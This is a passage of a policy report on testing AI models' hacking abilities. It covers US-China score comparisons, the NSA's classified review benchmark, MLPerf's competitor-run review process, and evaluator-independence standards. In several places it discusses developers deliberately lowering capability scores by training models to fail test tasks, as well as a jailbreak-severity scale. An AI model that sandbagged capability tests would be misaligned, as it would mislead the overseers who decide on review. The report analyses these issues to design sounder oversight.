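OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek open-weight model about 73%. In the harder scenario OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 and DeepSeek's 21. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian account, specifies that the percentages are averages over the two tests. If Vals simply averaged the two scenarios, the easier one works out as

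OpenAI: 2 × 81 − 87 = 75%

DeepSeek: 2 × 73 − 68 = 78%.

DeepSeek's model would then have been slightly ahead in the easier scenario and 19 points behind in the harder one. This fits Mediafax's remark that it matched or slightly beat OpenAI's on some parts. The 8-point average gap therefore does not show how much the difference depended on difficulty. Vals used only two networks, and neither account gives the number of attempts per model.

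Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security company Edera, pointed out that American laboratories might have stronger models that they had not released. Vals compared models that vetted customers could use with models that anyone could download. This is useful to defenders but doesn't show how far ahead the best American laboratory is.

### Tasks, budgets or models

Some of the gap reflects real differences in the models' abilities. In an independent evaluation described by Lawfare, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.5, was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi K3 had the same weakness half a year later. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models had not reached the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, although it relied partly on AISI's evidence.

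The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 may have seen few examples of exploit-writing in training. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. China's commerce ministry rejected American claims of industrial-scale copying as unfounded, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай отхвърли американските обвинения за дестилация на ИИ модели*. Even if the accusation is false, a developer that hadn't trained its model on exploit-writing would get the same result. GLM-5.3's jump on ExploitBench after Z.ai trained it on hacking tasks fits that explanation.

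The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends on the task. American models led by a lot on full exploits against a well-defended browser engine, by less on a long attack through a weakly defended network, and hardly at all on Vals's easier scenario.

Vals put the cost of an attempt at $2–3 with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's, or roughly 6 to 23 times as much. In AISI's tests, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. None of these comparisons gave each model the same amount of money to spend, a limitation that matters most to people who have to pay for the attempts.

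An attacker can also use more than one model. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, security researcher Noah Lebovic (2026) tested open-weight models on ten simulated targets with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. He found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on its own but approached problems differently, so the two together could do more than either alone. CAISI and AISI score one model at a time, so their tests don't measure this combined ability.

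## The classified US benchmark for advanced cyber capability

The White House chose a classified test for American models, whereas CAISI published its scores for Chinese models, most of them on tests that anyone can run. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which has the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, decide which AI models hack well enough to warrant a government review before release.

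### What the order requires

The scheme is in Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up. They had to consult other officials, including the head of NIST.

Their first job was to build a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains neither a threshold nor a definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress in July.

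The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials. NIST is not on that list. The "determination" could mean the choice of threshold or the verdict on a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, so the director would set the threshold and decide which models meet it.

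The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although many news reports describe them as the 30 days before public launch. If the partners had the model for a month before public launch, the government could see it two months before the public did.

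An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want to slow innovation.

Trump also ruled out using section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but that limit doesn't cover the government's other powers. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the government used export controls later in June to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the shutdown at 19 days. Developers could still refuse a review without breaking any rule, but they had just seen that the government could take a model off the market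 if it was worried about it.

### What exists since August

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not mention the benchmark. Nine days later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the administration had not said when testing would begin. There is therefore good public evidence that a framework exists, but much weaker evidence that the NSA has a finished test.

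The benchmark and threshold are classified. As Constantin points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the framework isn't classified, but the White House won't publish it. At a meeting on 4 August, officials showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies now work partly from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

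People familiar with the meeting have described some of the contents to reporters. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk, but that the last two terms are not clearly defined. One of Axios's sources said the government in effect expects developers to know when they are building such a model. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, it stays in a high-security environment, officials log who uses it, and the developer's staff have limited access.

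OpenAI is the only company known to have put a model through a review since the framework was finished. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra. "But we of course did it," he said of the voluntary process, according to Axios, as cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Other companies may have taken part without saying so, because neither they nor the government has to disclose participation or results. Nobody has publicly named a covered frontier model. Astra is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI put it at the highest cyber level of its own safety rules and it is hard to see which model would exceed the NSA's threshold if Astra did not.

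The civilian alternative has weakened. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes reports that, days after the order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI still published its Kimi K3 assessment in July, so any such request did not immediately end its work on Chinese models. By November, however, the renamed office had stopped publishing research, had no permanent leader and was informally reporting to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. If the office no longer publishes, the public has no US government score for an American model, because the NSA's is secret.

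### What developers get from taking part

On paper, the order keeps developers out of writing the test, because only the framework is to be designed with them. They have more influence over the framework, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. The invited companies learned what the process involved, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that no one else did.

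Developers may also learn how their models scored. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to officials. Hickok expects participating companies to learn their own results, though employees without a security clearance may not. A company that knows its score and how far it is from the threshold can plan its next launch better than a competitor that knows neither.

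Choosing the trusted partners may be worth more. Early access to a strong hacking model helps a bank or hospital network secure its systems and introduces it to the product. Anthropic already chose such partners for Project Glasswing. Under the framework, a developer and the government can choose them together, so the first customers for a covered model also have the government's endorsement. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with access to restricted models and finds no published criteria for joining them. Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

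Smaller developers could lose out if they know too little about the process to volunteer, a concern reported in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Others may be ineligible because the framework excludes open-weight models for now. Their makers avoid a delay of up to 30 days but cannot say that the government has reviewed their product. Nolan reports that some fear customers will move to "government-approved" closed models. In *SCOOP*, Mitchell (2026) reports being told that officials are considering adding open models.

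That fear is plausible but unproven. An approval that nobody can announce in any detail is a poor advertisement, and a review by an intelligence agency might put off foreign buyers. The benefit would be much larger if the administration allowed companies to advertise a completed review, as De Mooy suggests it could. Whether or not companies advertise their reviews, a short review hurts a large company less than a small one, because the large one can more easily manage for a month with little access to its newest model.

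Excluding open-weight models also leaves out the Chinese ones that worry Washington. Companies join to stay in the government's "good graces", a source said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers don't have that reason to join. The NSA could still run its benchmark on any model it can download, since section 3 doesn't limit the test to models that companies submit.

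OpenAI did not get the arrangement it preferred. In June its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked "when do you hit the capability threshold?" and argued for giving CAISI a larger role, according to Simple News Channel's *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026), a repost of a news story. He noted that CAISI already worked with the leading companies. OpenAI also wanted evaluations to be mandatory, which would cover competitors that might otherwise skip them. The proposal therefore served OpenAI's interests as well as its stated concern about safety.

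### The NSA's own stake

The NSA doesn't sell AI models, but it has some reason to set the threshold low. If it labels a model as covered, the framework invites the developer to give the government early access, and an intelligence agency can use a model that hacks well. Three days after signing the order, Trump instructed national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

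The White House has a reason to want the benchmark set high, since Trump worries about slowing American companies. The two pressures may cancel out, but outsiders can't see which one prevailed. There are also doubts about whether the agencies can do the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that CISA has lost a third of its staff.

### The case for a secret test

The usual reason to keep a test set private, that models train on published tasks, is weaker here than for a benchmark that ranks products. A developer that wants to avoid a government review has no reason to train its model on the NSA's tasks, because a higher score would make the label more likely. If the tasks leaked into training data by accident, the government would probably review a model that didn't need it, which is safer than failing to review one that did.

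A developer could, however, lower its model's score by training the model to refuse or fail the published tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. A secret test makes this much harder, and a secret threshold also makes it harder to land just below the cutoff.

Campus Technology suggests that publishing detailed benchmarks could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems. ExploitBench's grader can already serve that purpose, so much of the harm from publishing a similar test has already happened. The case for secrecy is strongest if the NSA's test uses flaws that nobody else knows about, because publishing it would reveal them. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

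Semafor's *View* is that the framework's real use is giving the government a head start on what is coming, including offensive and defensive knowledge it would want to keep private anyway. Semafor also suggests that the government may not have much to hide yet, because the private sector knows far more about testing AI. If so, the government may be keeping a weak test secret.

### What secrecy prevents

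Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly. The NSA could use the same threshold for every company and still treat two companies differently by testing their models with different token budgets. The model in AISI's illustration scores 5%, 17% or 30% depending on its token budget. If the threshold were 25%, that model would be covered only at the largest budget.

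Secrecy also makes mistakes last longer. Google could correct Meta's tasks because they were public, and AISI disclosed its own router error in Zero Energy. If the NSA makes a similar mistake, few people will be able to find it and none will have a duty to tell the public. Hickok notes that the order includes no unclassified report to Congress and no role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

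She also argues that the public can't use freedom-of-information requests. This is probably true of the benchmark but less clear for the framework, which isn't classified. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy of the framework and told Mitchell that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the non-profit Protect Democracy, reports that the group sued four agencies on 1 September for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. The government could release all of this without disclosing any test tasks.

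Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction is sound because the arguments about training data, exploits and detection all concern the tasks, and give little support for hiding who takes part, how long a review lasts or how the government chooses partners.

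### Making a secret test checkable

The Federation of American Scientists made two proposals on 9 October 2026. Under the first, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, and government officials would still make the final decision. Candidates include centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. These centres already do security work for the government and have secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers they would assess.

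This would keep the tasks secret and could catch many errors. An assessor with clearance could check that every task works, rerun a sample of the tests and confirm that each company's model got the same budget. But the Defense Department funds these centres and the NSA is part of that department, so the centres would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Letting them also report problems to an inspector general or to Congress would help.

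The second proposal would have NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. This would pose almost no security risk, because the criteria concern who gets a model, not how the NSA tests one. It would be the easiest proposal to adopt and would do the most for companies that the process now leaves out. But outsiders would also need a list of the partners to check whether officials followed the criteria.

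Neither proposal lets a developer predict whether its model will be covered. De Mooy's solution borrows from export controls, where the government publishes simple measures, such as processor speed or encryption key length, and keeps its assessment methods classified. For AI, one such measure is the amount of computing used in training. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the EU uses 10²⁵. De Mooy would use this measure only to decide which models to examine, because later training can add abilities with little extra computing. This approach would suit the NSA's test well, because developers would know when to expect a review while the tasks and the score that triggers the label stayed secret.

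De Mooy also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, a deadline for each review and yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews. The yearly figures would help outsiders notice uneven treatment, such as one company's reviews always taking longer, but only if the figures were broken down by company. Written reasons would help developers more than the public, since officials would have to remove some details.

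Six companies have agreed, under a separate accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors are to monitor the safety of the companies' models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nothing in the announced terms lets them see the NSA's test, so they won't fill this gap.

The NSA could also borrow a technique from Anthropic, which published hashes of files about flaws it couldn't yet disclose. Before each round, the agency could publish a hash of a file containing its tasks, threshold and test settings, then release the file once the tasks were obsolete. Outsiders could then confirm that it hadn't changed the rules after seeing a company's score. They would have to wait, perhaps for years, and in the meantime they couldn't judge from the hash whether the test was any good.

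## MLPerf: a benchmark run by competitors together

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast a computer system trains or runs AI models. Makers of AI hardware help write the tests, run them on their own machines and check each other's results before publication. The NSA's benchmark, by contrast, keeps AI companies away from the tasks and the scoring.

MLCommons, the consortium that owns MLPerf, grew out of the benchmark's launch in 2018. It has over 125 members and affiliates, according to MLCommons (2026). Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow only members and approved test partners to submit results for review, so nearly every company that MLPerf measures has ties to the body that runs it.

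### What MLPerf measures

A training score is the time a system takes to train a given model to an agreed quality. Mattson (2020), one of MLPerf's authors, gave the example of an image-recognition model that must reach 75.9% accuracy.

The target is there because raw speed is easy to inflate. Dell Technologies, which submits results, points out that a company can raise the number of training examples its system processes per second just by increasing the batch size, which is how many examples the model studies before each adjustment. But with larger batches, the model may need more examples to learn the same thing. MLPerf therefore measures

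training time = examples needed to reach the target / examples processed per second.

Suppose a larger batch size let a system process 50% more examples per second but doubled the number of examples it needed for training. The system would be 50% faster on a plain speed test, but MLPerf would show that training took a third longer.

MLPerf Inference, the other main suite, measures how quickly a system runs a finished model. Some of its tests require the system to keep 99% or 99.9% of a target accuracy, so a company can't gain speed by letting the answers get much worse.

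### How competitors write and check the tests

Under the MLCommons submission rules in force in May 2024, work on a new test starts about 28 weeks before the deadline for results. A working group chooses subjects by consensus or, failing that, by vote. A task force builds each test. An advisory board, meant to include people who don't submit results, approves the test, rejects it or asks for changes. In the last four weeks nobody may change the code, even to fix a bug.

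The companies that MLPerf measures build much of the benchmark. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026), MLCommons thanked staff from Nvidia and Krai for creating a text-to-video test, and staff from Dell and AMD for an object-recognition test. All four companies submit results. Sharing the work makes it harder for one company to shape a test around its own product.

Each test has a reference implementation, a program that carries out the task. MLCommons explains that companies in the closed division must use the same model and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) as the reference, so that only the hardware and supporting software differ. In the open division, companies may use any method that reaches the target quality.

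Each company runs the tests itself and submits its code, its logs and a description of its system. All submissions are due at the same moment, so no company can see a competitor's score and then keep tuning its own system. For inference tests, the chair waits until a week before the deadline to release the random numbers that shape the stream of queries. Half an hour after the deadline, every submitter gets a summary of the results.

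The review takes the next three weeks. Each company must examine at least one other submission, and MLCommons pairs companies that entered similar numbers of results. A reviewer who finds a problem files an objection under their company's name, citing the lines of code and the rule they break. The accused company can fix the code or contest the objection before a review committee, which includes a representative of every submitter.

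The committee operates on "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest". A company may vote on its own case because its competitors vote too. If members can't agree, the majority wins, with one vote for each submitting organisation. The chairs vote only to break a tie, and if none of them will vote, a random number generator decides. A company that loses must fix its submission, move it to the open division or withdraw it. The committee may overlook an error that changes performance by less than 2%, as long as it doesn't affect the ranking.

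This balance depends on who takes part. Training v6.0, in June 2026, had 24 submitters, and Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* lists 19 of the company's partners among them. A two-thirds majority, or 16 votes, can exclude a submission it judges contrary to MLPerf's purpose, so in theory Nvidia's partners could do that on their own. Organisations in the same corporate group share one vote, but business partners each have their own. There is no evidence that Nvidia's partners vote as a bloc, and some, such as Dell and Supermicro, also sell AMD systems. But votes are confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell if the partners were voting together.

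MLPerf is much better at keeping out false results than at stopping companies from hiding disappointing ones. Companies can withdraw any of their results until the middle of the third week, long after they have seen everyone else's. MLCommons later deletes the private copies of the submissions, so the public would probably never know if a company dropped out because it was far behind.

Companies submitting to the closed division must also run compliance tests, which check for breaches of some of the rules. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* describes a more thorough check, in which an auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, connects to the company's system, confirms that it matches the declared one and re-runs tests of the auditor's choice. The new results should be within about 2% of the old ones.

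To check whether the software has stored the answers, the auditor can ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that actually runs the model will then give bad answers at about the same speed, while one that stored the answers will still give good ones. The company must also show that its speed-ups work on other models, or on the same model with different settings.

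Another rule discourages companies from building a machine just for the test. To count as "available", a system must have a price, and at least one outside customer must already have bought or rented it. A company can enter an unfinished product as a "preview", but MLCommons marks the preview result invalid if the finished product doesn't match it in a later round.

After the committee settles the scores, MLCommons publishes the results and the code together. Any member can still object, and at least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint. If they take it up, they appoint an investigator, the first person in the process required to have no conflict of interest. The investigator's report is confidential, but MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* warns that published results sometimes change.

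### Advertising a score

Companies enter MLPerf largely to advertise their scores, and MLCommons uses its trademark to control how they do it. Anyone who publishes an unreviewed score must label it "unverified". A company may compare its result only with results from compatible versions of the same test, and it must state any difference in division, number of chips or verification. MLCommons can order a company to take down misleading material within three business days. It can also criticise the company publicly, ban it from future rounds or mark its results as permanently non-compliant.

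These rules affect press releases. In November 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced that it had trained a model 2.7 times faster on Nvidia's new Rubin chips than on an older generation. CoreWeave calculated the ratio from two official results, so it noted in a footnote that MLCommons had not verified it.

But the rules let companies choose flattering comparisons. When the Inference v6.0 results came out in April 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top spots. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the results only partly comparable because the companies had used different systems, models and scenarios. MLCommons also publishes a short statement from each submitter, and its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) notes that these statements don't reflect MLCommons' views.

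### Recent rounds and criticisms

Few organizations take part in MLPerf for an industry of this size. Inference v5.1, in September 2025, had a record 27 participants, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). The 24 submitters to Training v6.0 entered 95 systems built on 13 kinds of accelerator, the chips that do most of the computing in AI.

Many entries can't be compared with each other. In Training v6.1, in November 2026, Nvidia entered a cluster of 10,240 accelerators and Google one of 8,192, while the largest system with AMD chips had 128. Companies also choose which tests to enter. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German account, found only one clean three-way comparison, between two AMD chips and an older Nvidia one.

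Companies can also choose not to enter. Google is a founding member of MLCommons but didn't submit its current chip to Inference v6.0, where only Nvidia had results for every test. Kim concluded in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google had decided not to compete with Nvidia. Google did submit ten results to Training v6.1, some of them on Nvidia's chips. In IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, Nvidia's Dave Salvator praised MLPerf for bringing order to a "Wild West", though Nvidia usually wins and so has an interest in promoting the test.

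The other main criticism is that companies tune their systems to the test. Hardwareluxx reports that software changes alone raised AMD's results by about 20% on the same hardware, and Nvidia's by 20 to 85% depending on the model. Customers should get some of that speed, since systems entered as available must use software that customers can also get. But a company that knows months ahead which models MLPerf will use has a strong incentive to optimise those first, so an improvement that passes an audit can still help the tested models more than a customer's own.

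MLCommons limits the value of such tuning by replacing its tests. Training v5.0 replaced a test based on the old GPT-3 model with one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was closer to current models (MLCommons, 2025). Version 6.0 added two tests and version 6.1 two more. MLCommons retires tests because the industry has moved to newer models, not because anyone has solved them. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports a 5.58-fold improvement since version 4.0, and a faster system could still score higher.

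### SPEC, the TPC and database licences

Mattson lists two older consortia among MLPerf's forerunners. One of them, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), publishes tests of processor speed, and its members include the big chipmakers. In February 2024 it disciplined one of its most important members, Intel, by marking more than 2,600 already published results for Intel processors as non-compliant. Intel's compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, contained an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of one test program and its data. The optimisation sped up that program but would have helped few others.

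The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which tests database systems, traditionally requires an auditor to approve a result before publication. The company seeking the result pays the auditor, much as AI developers pay Irregular, but the council decides who is qualified. TPC results also include the price of the system, so buyers can see both its speed and the cost of each unit of work. Cyber tests that cap turns or tokens would benefit from the same pricing rule.

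Some database companies tried to prevent comparison. After researchers at the University of Wisconsin published unflattering benchmark results in 1983, Oracle's licence came to forbid customers from publishing such results without permission, and other companies adopted similar terms. Engineers call this the DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, one of the researchers. An AI developer could also prevent comparison by interpreting its terms of service strictly.

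### What would carry over to hacking tests

An agreed definition of success would carry over easily from MLPerf to a hacking benchmark. Before the runs, competitors would need to agree on whether a flag counts only if the model used the intended flaw, as it does on ExploitGym.

The closed and open divisions would suit hacking tests. Every model would have the same harness, token budget and number of attempts in the closed division, while developers would bring their own harnesses to the open one. ExploitGym ranked pairs of model and harness, and two divisions would have helped to separate the effects of each. The difference between a model's two scores would also indicate how much it gained from elicitation. Competitors would still have to agree on the common harness, because a shared harness can favour one model, as Anthropic's did when the company tested OpenAI's models in 2025.

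Self-run submissions would work less well for a hacking benchmark. Anyone with enough money can buy a commercially available MLPerf system and run the published code, but outsiders can't re-run a closed model with its safeguards disabled. Reviewers would depend on the developer's logs, which would contain working exploits. MLPerf lets every submitter read every submission. Here, that would give competitors material for training their own models, and a leak could help attackers. Software could run each exploit against a fresh copy of the target, as ExploitBench's does, and confirm that it works without showing it to competitors. But the software couldn't show whether a developer had seriously tried the tasks its model failed.

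MLPerf has little protection against deliberately low scores because it hardly needs any. Companies enter to look fast, so their competitors look for inflated results, and MLCommons designed its objections, compliance tests and audits to find them. In a hacking test, a high score can bring extra precautions or a government review, so every leading developer might prefer a low one. Without conflicting interests, developers would have little reason to complain about each other's poor harnesses or small budgets.

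Audits would also be more expensive. An auditor who wanted to measure the success rate of a model that solves half its tasks to within two percentage points, 19 times out of 20, would need about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

independent attempts. At the $10 or so that AISI paid for a 50-million-token attempt at a puzzle, that comes to $24,000. At $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, it comes to about $400,000.

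Besides damaging the model, an auditor could change a hacking task so that the published solution no longer works, then run the model again. A model with real skill should succeed about as often as before, while one that had memorised the solution would probably fail.

MLPerf's advertising rules would be the easiest part to copy. Under similar rules, Z.ai would have had to call its ExploitBench scores unverified, and OpenAI would have had to say the same of its 100% score for GPT-6 Astra. If the rules treated budgets and numbers of attempts like chip counts, both companies would also have had to state them. But the rules wouldn't have made OpenAI include Mythos Preview in its CyberGym chart, since MLPerf doesn't require a company to show every competitor. The owner of a hacking benchmark would also need to hold a trademark and be willing to enforce it.

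MLPerf's schedule is too slow for a hacking benchmark. Lyptus estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 5.7 months. In the 28 weeks between the start of MLPerf's process and the deadline, that length would grow to about 2.2 times its starting value. A group that set the right difficulty at the start could find its test nearly saturated before the first score came out, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

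Publishing the tasks is the hardest feature of MLPerf to carry over to hacking benchmarks. A hardware company that knows the test in advance still has to run the computation, and the score measures how fast it does so. But a model can score well on a hacking task because it saw the solution in training. If the task uses a flaw that some systems still have, publishing the solution could also help attackers.

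### AILuminate and the Frontier Model Forum

MLCommons already runs a test with hidden questions, called AILuminate, which it launched in December 2024. The test sends chatbots thousands of prompts that invite harmful answers, such as advice on committing crimes, and grades each chatbot on how often it responds badly. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, while MLCommons keeps another secret for the official test.

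MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* are stricter than MLPerf's rules. Publishing unofficial results is "strictly prohibited", even with a warning label. This stops developers from publishing scores on prompts they could have prepared for. But it also stops a researcher who runs part of the test from publishing a result that contradicts the official one, much as the old database licences did.

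A hacking benchmark could use the same split between public practice tasks and hidden ones. Outsiders could inspect the practice tasks to judge the test's quality. If a model did much better on the practice tasks than on equally difficult hidden ones, its developer had probably trained it on the practice tasks. This would give outsiders more information than AISI's or Irregular's private tests do, although a mistake in a hidden task could still go unnoticed.

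AILuminate is only a partial precedent, though, because it measures what a chatbot is willing to say. To measure hacking skill, MLCommons would have to run simulated systems for hours and get models with their safeguards disabled. Developers could also record the hidden tasks as their models attempted them, so MLCommons would need either a contract clause barring developers from keeping the tasks or new tasks for each round.

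MLCommons doesn't offer a hacking benchmark. The site menu on its *MLPerf Automotive* page lists 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as data storage, phones and chatbot safety, but none on cyber-offence. The menu also lists working groups on security and on AI agents, either of which could plausibly take up the subject.

The Frontier Model Forum has produced shared guidance on cyber risk but no shared test of hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Forum's latest draft, a common scale from November 2026 for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Ratings depend on how much hacking ability the jailbreak unlocks and how easily others could find and use it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. The scale rates safeguard failures, not models, but its top mark for ability gained goes to a jailbreak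 that makes a model about as capable as it would be without safeguards. Applying that mark consistently requires a capability test, and each company would have to supply its own.

ExploitGym has authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it comes closer to a joint hacking benchmark than anything from either consortium. But it doesn't have MLPerf's fixed rounds, compulsory reviews or rules on advertising.

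### Pooling competitors' tasks

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, agreed to build a hacking test together and each wrote 40 tasks. In this invented example, each model solves 80% of its own maker's tasks and 50% of the tasks the other two wrote. The scores, in percent, depend on which tasks count:

| Tasks that count | A's model | B's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tasks by A | 80 | 50 | 50 |
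| All 120 tasks | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The 80 tasks by the other two developers | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If A writes the whole test, its model wins by 30 points even though the three models are equally good. Pooling the tasks removes A's advantage, since each model then scores (80 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 60. But each model's score is still raised by its own maker's tasks. If a safety rule required extra precautions at 55%, all three models would exceed that threshold on the pooled test, but they would score only 50% if their own makers' tasks were excluded.

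Which score is better depends on why the models do so well on their own developers' tasks. If the developers trained them on those tasks, the 80% reflects contamination and 50% is more accurate. If the developers know how to get the most out of their own models, competitors could be underestimating all three, and 50% would be too low for a safety decision.

Excluding a developer's own tasks from its score also gives it a reason to write very hard ones. Suppose C does this, so that A's and B's models solve only 30% of its tasks. A and B now each score (50 + 30) / 2 = 40% on the other two developers' tasks, while C still scores 50% because its own tasks don't count toward its score. C gains a 10-point lead without having a better model. Pooling all the tasks doesn't solve this. If C's model still solves 80% of its own tasks, it scores 60% and the others about 53%.

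A fairer method is to compare each pair of models only on tasks by the third developer. A and B both score 30% on C's tasks, A and C both score 50% on B's, and B and C both score 50% on A's, so every comparison is a tie. The disadvantage is that each one uses only 40 tasks. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference between two models that each solve half the tasks is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.11,

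or 11 points, so the test could easily miss a real 10-point lead.

None of these methods protects against an interest that all three developers share. If each wanted low scores, all three could write tasks far beyond any current model, and the comparisons would still come out as ties. To prevent this, people outside the three companies would have to write some of the tasks and have the power to reject the developers' tasks.

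## Rules on evaluator independence and conflicts of interest

MLPerf lets competitors check one another and relies on their opposing interests to keep them honest. Third-party evaluators of AI models have mostly started from the opposite principle, that a tester should have as few ties as possible to the company it tests. Their best-known attempt to write this down is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum dated 4 December 2025.

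### AEF-1 and the people who wrote it

The forum is a network of twelve research and policy organisations. Transluce, a non-profit that makes tools for examining AI models, founded it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, chairs the forum and is the first named author of AEF-1. His co-authors include Charles Foster and Michael Chen of METR. Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules, which was probably unavoidable in 2025, when few other people knew the work. But OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Transluce and METR.

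Under AEF-1, the developer of the system being tested must not control the evaluator, either financially or organisationally, though it can apparently still pay for the test. The evaluator must also clearly disclose any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation, including equity that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and project staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results.

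The forum went further in September 2026, in an open letter about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets conditions on four of the matters that decide how far a reader can trust a test:

- Funding: the evaluator accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings, and has no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models).
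- Ownership: frontier AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluator.
- Editorial control: the evaluator has full control of what it writes.
- Disclosure: the evaluator publishes its methods, its findings, the kind of access it had and the broader terms of the work.

The letter also calls on companies to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. More than 100 people signed it at first, and Transluce now reports over 200 signatories.

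A company like Irregular would find it hard to comply with the ban on other business, because it sells tests to several of the leading developers. METR would find it easier because it doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens.

METR is also the clearest example of an organisation using AEF-1. It included the checklist in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 and in an assessment of Anthropic that November. Adoption is voluntary, and an evaluator that ignores the standard loses only some credibility. Even a partly completed checklist would have improved Irregular's assessment of Kimi K3.

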